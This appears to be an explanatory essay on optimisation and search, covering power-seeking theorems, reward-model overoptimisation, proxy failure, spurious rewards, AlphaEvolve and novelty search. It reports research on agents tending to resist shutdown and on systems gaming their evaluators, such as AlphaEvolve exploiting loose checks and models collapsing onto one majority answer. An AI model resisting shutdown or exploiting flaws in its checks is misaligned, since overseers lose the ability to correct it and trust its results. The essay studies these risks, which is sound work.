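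(d − 1)^κ / m.

A programmer can reduce the search by restating the problem so that fewer parts depend on one another. Silva's conservation law is that each bit of structure put in this way saves at most one bit of search, which means that it can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. In symbols,

K(restatement) + log₂(search) ≥ c × K(sequence) − O(log N),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and N is the length of the sequence. The number c is log₂(d − 1)/log₂ d, which is about 0.995 when there are 54 possible settings. Ignoring the small corrections, if the shortest program for a sequence takes 60 bits, a search without any such structure may need to score about 2⁶⁰ candidates. With 20 bits of structure it may still need about 2⁴⁰.

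This form of the law applies only when the search learns solely from scores, and those scores show only whether a candidate reproduces the entire sequence. There must be a single correct program, as complex as the space of candidates, and its fixed parts must have a short description. The restatement must also preserve the scores and the dependencies between parts, and add no solutions. The law concerns the worst case, and a problem whose scores reward partial progress can be much easier.

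Methods that work out part of the answer directly from the data can avoid this computation, but they miss some solvable problems. Silva's system combines both approaches and found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences. Each program was shorter than the data it was fitted to, and the system also correctly predicted terms it had not seen. It tended either to succeed well within its ten-minute limit or to run out of time. Silva takes this as agreeing with the theory, but concedes that the system's internal deadlines affect the timings.

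The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude models to help develop and check the proofs. It deserves more caution than the no-free-lunch theorem, which has a proof short enough to check by hand. If the law holds, it limits how efficiently someone can reach a target that the score already defines.

### Three outcomes against one

So far, the candidates have been indistinguishable until they were scored. Real choices are often less symmetrical, because some actions leave more options open than others. Suppose an agent can go left and get outcome D, or go right and then choose between A, B and C. Each outcome comes first in six of the 24 strict orderings of the four, so going right is best under 18 orderings and going left under six. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goal and considered all 24 orderings equally likely should put the odds that it will go right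 at three to one.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) generalises this to agents that make many decisions in a row. Its models have a finite number of states, a set of actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Turner and colleagues keep the states and actions fixed and shuffle the rewards among the states, as Igel and Toussaint shuffle scores among candidates. One action is favoured over another for most goals if, whatever the starting rewards, it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other action.

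Their proof pairs up goals. In the example, swapping D with A in an ordering that puts D first gives an ordering that puts A first. Each of the six orderings that favour going left is therefore paired with one that favours going right. The remaining 12 orderings, which put B or C first, also favour going right. In general, the argument works when the possible futures after one action include a copy of the possible futures after the other.

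Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward, across many possible goals, that an agent can obtain from then on if it acts optimally. When rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a state that leads only to D has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can go to A, B or C and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

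Being shut down often leaves an agent with fewer options, as dying does in the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies is stuck on a single final screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. For most ways of assigning rewards to situations, an agent maximising its long-run average reward therefore does best by staying alive, even though few of these rewards resemble the game's own score. Turner and colleagues infer that an agent pursuing such a reward in the real world would generally stop people from switching it off if it could.

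### How much the count predicts

Their results are about optimal agents in finite models, and they acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that real agents usually see only part of their surroundings. They also note that designers don't choose rewards at random. If a designer deliberately rewards D, it doesn't matter that 18 of the 24 orderings favour going right. In some environments, gaining power is also a detour for most goals. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to many decision procedures that need not be optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. He has since warned against using theorems about optimal behaviour to predict what training will produce.

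In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a more limited conclusion about the claim, associated with Nick Bostrom, that agents with very different goals would want many of the same things, such as survival and resources. He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour actions that give it more choices later, to leave less to chance, and to keep its desires unchanged. But he found no similar tendency towards the other things on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

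The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* that the claim about power has some truth but may have little predictive value, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. For instance, a million dollars opens up more possibilities than a year of free time for some people and fewer for others.

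The count also depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Suppose D is a holiday by the sea, and we count each of the five beaches the agent could choose as a separate outcome. There are now eight outcomes, five of them on the left, so going left is best under five eighths of the orderings. The prediction has reversed, although only our description of the agent's situation has changed. Turner and colleagues' theorems are correct for a given list of states, but they don't determine which list to use. This may matter less for shutdown, since an agent that no longer runs can't choose between different ways of being off.

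These objections make the tendency a weaker forecast, but not a worthless one. If AI developers give agents many different goals, and most of them are easier to achieve by staying switched on, it would be unwise to assume that a particular agent will accept being switched off.

But a tendency across goals does not give an agent a goal. An agent that goes right because it wants A will take A, and it loses nothing if someone then removes B and C. One that wants D will go left, however many orderings favour going right. An agent indifferent between all four outcomes has no reason to go either way. It might keep its options open in case it wants something later, but only if it already cares about satisfying its future wants.

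## What happens when the score is wrong, random or missing?

If a search favours whatever its evaluator scores highly, a stronger search should end up further from the intended goal when the score is wrong, and no search should make progress towards it when the score is random. Most experiments fit this prediction. The main apparent exception is a 2025 report that a language model got much better at mathematics after training with rewards decided by coin flips.

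### Exact search and the empty translation

A neural translation program gives every possible output a probability, calculated word by word, and searches for one with a high probability. It can't check them all, so it normally uses beam search, which extends only a few promising partial translations at a time. Beam search often misses the most probable output, so one might expect a more thorough search to translate better.

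Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this with a search that always finds the most probable output. Each extra word lowers a translation's probability, so the search can abandon a partial translation once it becomes less probable than a complete one already found. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

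| Search | Missed the most probable output | Empty outputs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partial translation at a time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Ten at a time | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This happens because the probability of a long output is the product of many numbers below 1. If each word in a twenty-word translation has a probability of one half, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million, so an empty output with a probability of one in 100,000 is more probable. The most probable output was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three other translation systems had the same fault, though the best of them gave an empty output for only 25.8% of sentences.

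The fault was in the score, since exact search did well when the score was better. On about half of the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to outputs as long as the human translation, and it reached a BLEU of 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. A translation system in actual use would not know the right length in advance, so the restriction showed where the problem was but was not a practical fix.

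They blamed the model for giving empty outputs too much probability. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model of the training data could rank a bad output as the most probable. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts, and a small share of the training examples are replaced by one of ten bad outputs. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable one once the share of bad examples exceeds about 8 in 10³⁰. Just above that share, a search for the most probable output will always return a bad one, even though sampling from the model would almost never produce one.

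The same objective can also work well. If a model writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability one tenth, the most probable story has no misspellings. A random sample has ten on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none.

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a general language model, to each of 1,000 prompts. The response was empty for 70.7% of them. For two versions of the model with further training on instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that when empty responses were ruled out, LLaMA-7B's most probable response was a fragment of typesetting code, "\end{code}", for 17.2% of prompts.

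### Searching against a learned reward

Human judgements are expensive, so chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as a proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a search raises this score. To avoid paying people for every measurement, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then used these proxies to select answers or train the model that wrote them.

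The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

α measures how fast the reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the result for 60,000. With reinforcement learning, which changes the model instead of selecting among its answers, the reward rose and fell in a similar way, following the formula d(α − β log d).

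Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers that score two points higher on the proxy then raises the gold reward by one point on average. Half of the proxy's gain is noise, but searching harder still doesn't make the answers worse on average. A fall requires another kind of error, such as scores that become less reliable for unusual answers.

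Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance at predicting preferences, and optimising them gained little. The gold reward was also a model's output, so the experiment measured how far answers drifted from what that model scored highly, not from what people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found, using GPT-4 as the judge, that much the same curve fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. These methods still optimise a proxy, because the comparisons determine which answers the training favours.

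More search also can't extract information that the comparisons don't contain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a search moves a distance K from the original model and the proxy comes from M comparisons, the expected gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

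where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Nothing is known about any other answer, so its expected quality is average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further search cannot raise this limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 40%.

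Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward. This reward grew roughly as √(log M), far more slowly than √M. But log M fitted about as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

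A more capable learner can also do worse on a bad proxy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification (2022)* trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty proxy rewards. For some of these, the true reward dropped suddenly with larger agents, although smaller agents had behaved acceptably with the same proxy.

### When must a proxy fail?

These experiments don't show whether every incomplete proxy eventually does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several things people value and limited resources for producing them. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of these things. If the robot settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits must be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could raise the proxy further by taking resources from the omitted things.

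Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. None of the four can go below zero, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the proxy counts only the first two, the system may pass through the best possible state, 5, 5, 5 and 5, with a total of 20. But it will end near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a total of about 14, which is worse than where it began.

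Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the damage has no limit. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a compact set. Optimising any such incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the things the proxy omits can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth makes two objections to this condition. It excludes any utility function with a lowest value, although proxies can surely fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The condition also doesn't imply that harm will occur, since the omitted things may be unable to fall far enough. Suppose we value x + y, can choose any non-negative amounts with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and maximise only x. We end at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the total value from 6 to about 4.25 if we started at (3, 3),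 but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if we started at (2, 2).

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. It holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), so it separates the two cases correctly. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because we must already know that reducing the feature to its minimum would outweigh any gains elsewhere. It is useful for showing what to check before trusting a proxy. Neth suggests that if we can at least tell whether things are getting better or worse, we should stop optimising when they get worse and look for another proxy.

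A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding more than the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* examines agents that also receive a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1,000 points but takes 100,000 steps each time, an average of 0.01 points per step. If the proxy also gives one point for each step the agent holds money it must spend to reach the goal, an agent that maximises its average score will never spend the money.

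### One wrong score out of 256

A proxy can be accurate for almost every input and still have a very bad optimum. The earlier score counted ones but gave 9 to 00000000. It was wrong about only one of the 256 strings, but that error made a complete search return the string with the fewest ones. Testing the score on 100 different strings chosen at random would have missed the error 61% of the time.

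In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version. They suppose that developers can guarantee that an agent's values match human values on all but a small share of possible states. Both sets of values run from 0 to 1. If people value some states more than others but give none a perfect 1, a single disagreement is enough to allow a catastrophic proxy, one whose optimisation leads to the worst state. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches and agrees with its designers about three of the four settings, but it gives a value of 1 to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also be wrong about each of those, so the guarantee can more easily rule one out.

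For continuous worlds, no test of this kind is strict enough, because one can always add a spike to the score at the worst state, narrow enough to pass the test and high enough to be the new maximum. Even an agent that values everything people value may weigh those things differently. A restaurant program whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could sacrifice all the satisfaction to serve more meals.

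These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the spike in their proof isn't a natural function for a system to learn. They recommend limiting how hard an agent optimises, for instance with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best. With the faulty string score, a program that picks at random from the top 25 strings returns 00000000 only 4% of the time. The drawback is that it also returns 11111111 only 4% of the time.

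### Finding an answer and returning it

A search without a reliable score for its finished answers may find a correct answer and fail to select it. Drawing more samples never lowers coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one model solved 15.9% of a set of software repair tasks with a single attempt and 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, coverage kept growing over thousands of samples, but the usual methods of selecting an answer stopped improving after a few hundred.

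In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, by making the samples more varied. Their method asks a language model for observations about a programming problem, combines these into different plans, and turns each plan into code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% of the problems in a competitive programming benchmark with one attempt. With 200 attempts, coverage was 55.6% using ordinary sampling and 77.0% using varied plans. Wang and colleagues point out that programming suits this approach because tests can identify a working program, whereas a system that writes 200 poems still needs a way to choose one.

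Majority voting needs no tests because it returns the most common answer. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, twenty samples will include the correct answer with 99.9% probability. But adding samples makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer. The vote optimises how common an answer is, which is a good proxy for correctness only when the most common answer is right.

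An imperfect test has a similar limit. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and a test passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Of every 10,000 samples, about 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones will pass, so only about 17% of the answers that pass are correct, however many samples we draw. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* and conclude that a weak model with a test that passes some wrong answers may never match a single attempt by a strong model.

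Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how the two problems interact. Let ε be the typical error of a reward model on the answers a language model usually gives, and let C measure how rare the ideal answers are. If there is one ideal answer and the model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. In the worst case, any method that samples and scores answers falls short of the ideal by at least

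¼√(C × ε²).

With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.25. A reward model with a typical error of 0.1 could be exactly right about 99% of the answers and completely wrong about the remaining 1%, which may include the ideal answer.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n sampling gets worse beyond some number of samples. Their alternative gives less weight to high scores for answers the language model rarely gives. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the alternative kept its gains. This changes the selection rule, but it would not help if the reward model carried no information about quality.

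### Training on coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a reward that worked despite carrying no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. In training, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

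| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting | 13.8 |

The same false rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama, which suggests that the rewards themselves weren't teaching mathematics. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often reasoned by writing code, even though it couldn't run it, and was more accurate when it did so. After training, the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with false rewards.

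Scoring answers by coin flip favours no answer over another, so its effects on the model should cancel out on average. But the training method uses a rule called clipping to limit how much each step can change a word's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%. A word at 85% would have a limit of 102%, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. When they removed clipping, coin-flip scores no longer gave a consistent improvement.

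Other researchers questioned the size of the gains. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed more than half of the problems word for word, compared with about 4% for a Llama model, so Qwen had probably seen them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) found that several papers on this kind of training had reported starting scores well below those the same models achieve in careful tests. Part of the apparent gain may therefore have come from models learning to present answers in the expected format.

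The skill, and perhaps some of the answers, most plausibly came from the model's earlier training. The coin flips added no preference between answers, but clipping did. It acted as an implicit objective, roughly to reinforce what the model already tended to do, and this helped because the model's most common habit happened to be a good one. The result would have been evidence for optimisation without any objective if the gains had persisted without clipping and appeared across unrelated models.

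### Training on agreement and confidence

Rewards based on a model's own answers are easier to understand, because they do rank the answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. This more than doubled its score on a difficult mathematics competition, without using the correct answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a model's confidence as the reward instead, and their mathematics results came close to those from training on correct answers.

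These models were trained without an answer key, but someone still chose to reward agreement or confidence. Both are reasonable proxies for correctness when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. For example, if 40% of its answers are correct and the rest are spread over many different mistakes, rewarding the most common answer can push the 40% towards 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, the same training will make that mistake more frequent.

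These proxies also fail if training continues for long enough. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues found that training on majority votes at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but performance then collapsed. The model had learned to give the same answer to every problem, which maximises the reward because identical attempts always agree with the majority.

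### Evolving programs against an evaluator

Program search has produced impressive recent results using scores that people wrote. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, the user supplies an initial program and an evaluation function. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluation function runs and scores each new version, and a database stores good and varied versions for later proposals to build on.

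AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, recovering about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Its users didn't need to know the new matrix method in advance, but they had to be able to check whether a proposed method multiplies matrices correctly and count the multiplications it uses. An evaluation function discards the language models' many bad ideas, and its scores also determine which programs are included in the models' next prompts. AlphaEvolve can't be applied in this form to problems for which nobody can write an evaluation function.

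The evaluator must also be strict. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported that it sometimes exploited flaws in their checks instead of solving the problem. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points, a search can produce a function that is negative between them. The more a system searches, the more likely it is to find such a flaw, so they had to write stricter evaluators.

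Later systems have made the proposals more efficient. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, searched for a way to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and set a record after testing only about 150 programs. It needed fewer tests because it was better at choosing which programs to modify and rejected proposals too similar to earlier ones. It still ranked arrangements by the sum of their radii, so a user who wanted the largest single circle would have had to change the evaluator.

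## Does searching for novelty do without an objective?

A program search that keeps varied candidates usually still ranks them by how well they do the task. Novelty search drops the task score. It favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they are better at the task, and it sometimes reaches a goal far more reliably than a search aimed at that goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, conclude that ignoring the objective is the best way to solve some problems. If nothing else takes the objective's place, novelty search is a counterexample to the claim that search can only optimise for a standard supplied from outside it.

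### How to score a candidate for being different

The method works like this:

1. Run each candidate and record a description of what it does, called its behaviour.
2. Compare this with the behaviours of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates. The candidate's novelty is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest.
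3. Breed the most novel candidates by mixing and slightly changing them, and add any whose novelty exceeds a threshold to the archive.
4. Repeat with the offspring.

Suppose the candidates are eight-bit strings, k is 2, and the archive holds 00000111, 00001111, 11110000 and 11111000. If a string's behaviour is its number of ones, the archived strings have behaviours of 3, 4, 4 and 5. A new string with eight ones is 3 away from its nearest neighbour and 4 away from the next, so its novelty is 3.5. If a string's behaviour is instead its number of changes between neighbouring bits, all four archived strings have a behaviour of 1, and the scores come out differently:

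| New string | Novelty by ones | Novelty by changes |
|---|---|---|
| 11111111 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 00000000 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 01010101 | 0 | 6 |

Neither column favours having more ones, since 00000000 always scores as high as 11111111. The scores also change during the search. If 11111111 joins the archive, a second copy has a novelty of only 1.5 by number of ones. Once the archive holds two strings for each possible number of ones, every string scores 0 and the program again has a constant objective. Until then, the scores rank all the strings at each step, and the ranking depends on which behaviour someone chose to record.

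### Dead ends close to the goal

Novelty search is meant for deceptive problems, where improving on the obvious measure of progress leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley's example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them further in. The string score that counted 1s but gave 9 to 00000000 was deceptive too, because each 1 that a hill-climber added raised its score but took it further from the optimum.

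Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in two mazes. A small neural network steers the robot, which has a fixed time to get within five units of the goal. The objective-based search scores a robot by its final straight-line distance from the goal, ignoring walls, so a robot that finishes in a dead end next to the goal scores well. In novelty search, a robot's behaviour is the place where it finishes. A third version gave every robot a random score. The three versions were otherwise the same, and each had 40 runs on each maze.

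| What the score rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average to solve the medium maze, while objective-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, where the path to the goal first leads well away from it, rewarding robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. When novelty search solved that maze, it took 35,109 evaluations on average.

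They also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, running each method 50 times. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. Its best robot walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best robot from the distance search. A robot that lunges forwards and falls still covers some ground, so rewarding distance can favour this behaviour over the clumsy swinging movements from which walking develops. They did not run a random control for walking.

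The random control in the maze experiments is the most relevant evidence on whether search needs an objective. Random selection generates new robots in the same way as novelty search, but its scores are unrelated to what the robots do. It solved the hard maze about a tenth as often as novelty search, so generating candidates was not enough to match novelty search's results.

### Who decides what counts as different

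Critics answer that novelty is itself the score that novelty search maximises. Even sympathetic descriptions support them. *Abandoning Objectives* states that the method "explicitly maximizes novelty", and *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) describes it as having no explicit task objective "other than to maximise novelty". A programmer defined that score, so it is a specified objective.

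A person also chose the behaviour description. Recording where a robot finishes suits a maze, because the task is to get somewhere. If the description had been the number of turns a robot makes, robots could have earned high scores by spinning on the spot. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) object in *Agent Spaces* that this choice makes both the exploration and the final result depend on the practitioner's beliefs. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) acknowledges that designing the description often requires knowing which features of behaviour matter for the task. Raisbeck and colleagues discuss a more general description, which lists the actions an agent would take in a set of situations, but someone still has to choose the situations and decide how much each one counts.

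In Lehman and Stanley's further experiments, novelty search still solved the hard maze when the robot's behaviour was described in detail, with 200 positions along its route. It also succeeded with a coarse description that used only 16 squares, though this took about three times as many evaluations. But only 11 of 40 runs succeeded when the description was the robot's distance from the goal. A robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path can be equally far from the goal, in which case they get the same description.

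Novelty search also works poorly when there are too many ways to be different. After Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, robots could score as novel by wandering to new places outside the maze, and only 5 of 100 runs reached the goal. Objective-based search reached it in 2 of 100. So the walls had partly guided the search, by making it hard to do anything new without learning to get through the maze.

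Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, accept that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted spaces. To address this, they let a person pick the behaviours that look promising and use novelty search to generate variations on them. This solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. The method needs no formula for what is promising, but the person's hunches become part of the selection rule.

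The success rates also depend on an outside goal. The program checks every robot against that goal and stops when one reaches it, although novelty search doesn't use the goal to choose which robots breed. Without the check, the search would keep producing robots that finish in slightly different places, with no basis for returning the one that solved the maze.

None of this undermines the practical finding that a score that ignores the goal can guide a search better than the score used to judge finished answers. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general, because it doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one. In a later replication that they report, rewarding novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal gave more exact solutions.

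### Breeding a skull

Stanley's other main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. A small network generates each picture by computing the brightness of every point from its position. The site displays 15 pictures, the user picks the ones they like, and the program produces variations on them. Users can also continue from pictures that others have published. Users bred recognisable butterflies, cars and skulls, although the site as a whole had no target.

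In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six of these pictures again with the same algorithm. This time each picture was a target, and they scored candidates by how closely they matched it in brightness and in the changes between neighbouring points. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 candidates.

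| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The successful copies were also needlessly complicated. The original crescent's network has 7 connections, and the copies had 26 on average.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate similarity score would have done even worse. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a score that measured likeness to a skull perfectly would have eliminated them. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley recalls breeding a car by accident. He was trying to get more alien faces from one that another user had bred, when its eyes moved down and turned into wheels.

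The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the automated search had to produce one particular picture, while Picbreeder's users could have stopped at anything they liked. If you deal 13 cards from a shuffled pack, you will always get some hand, but you could deal for the rest of your life without getting the same one again. Woolley and Stanley anticipate this objection and reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is to produce interesting pictures regularly. That standard is reasonable, but nobody applied it to the automated search.

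Picbreeder also had many objectives. In his slides, Stanley describes the space of possible pictures as desolate, because almost all of them look like dull smudges. Users found the exceptions by repeatedly choosing the pictures they preferred. At every step someone's preference decided which pictures had offspring, even though the users didn't share a goal and their tastes conflicted and changed.

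*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) used gradient descent to train networks to reproduce the Picbreeder skull, butterfly and apple. This succeeded, so making a picture the target can work with a suitable algorithm. But the trained networks were much less organised inside than the Picbreeder ones. Varying the weights of the two butterfly networks in random directions produced clearly more orderly changes in the Picbreeder network. This supports Woolley and Stanley's view that the way a search finds something affects how it is built. The difference may arise because Picbreeder users kept choosing from variations, which favours networks that produce sensible pictures when changed slightly, whereas a score for matching one picture doesn't favour such networks.

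### Having a direction without a destination

Defenders of novelty search reply by distinguishing a target from a gradient of interest. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, use "objective" to mean a fixed point or set of points that a search tries to reach. In their view, a fixed goal eventually stops innovation, because the search either gets stuck on the way or reaches the goal and has nothing left to do. Novelty guides each step of a search without specifying where it should end. Stanley's slides describe this as "still based on information, just different information".

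In OSV's interview *The Trap of the Objective*, Stanley also rejects the idea that following one's interests means acting at random. When he judges something interesting, he draws on his whole life's experience, which he argues is often more information than anyone has about a distant goal.

Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, doubts that novelty search does without an objective. He sees novelty search in mazes as essentially a variant of a standard path-planning method that spreads through unexplored space. He also thinks creative people usually have a goal, though a vague one. Stanley and Lehman had cited Elvis Presley, whose sound came from playing around in the studio, as a case of discovery without an objective, but Hertzmann answers that Elvis and his band were trying to record a good song.

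Much of this dispute is about what "objective" means. Someone who explores a city by always taking the street they know least is not heading anywhere in particular, so on Lehman and Stanley's definition they have no objective. But they are still ranking the streets, and someone who always took the busiest street would end up somewhere else. Novelty search likewise has no destination, but it still needs a way to compare candidates. If Stanley is right that a person's sense of what is interesting contains a lifetime of information, that information comes from the person rather than the search.

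### Surprise, curiosity and options

Novelty is one of several scores that leave out the task. Another is surprise, which Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) use in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* to reward behaviour that differs from the behaviour predicted from recent trends. If every card in a game so far has been different, a repeated card is surprising but not novel. On 60 generated mazes, surprise search succeeded more often than novelty search and was faster on average. It compares behaviour with a prediction instead of with past behaviour, and someone has to choose how the program makes that prediction.

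Curiosity works in a similar way in reinforcement learning. A common version, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, rewards an agent when it fails to predict what its actions will lead to. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested agents with only this kind of reward in 54 environments, including many Atari games, and found that they often scored well. This is partly because of how people design games. Losing sends the player back to a familiar opening scene, which is predictable, while playing well leads to new scenes. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, it learned to get through the maze much more slowly, because the random channels remained unpredictable and kept rewarding it.

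An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can keep watching television static, which it can't learn to predict. A more powerful learner with the same reward would be better at finding static. One remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead. Under either reward, the agent is maximising a quantity that its designers chose.

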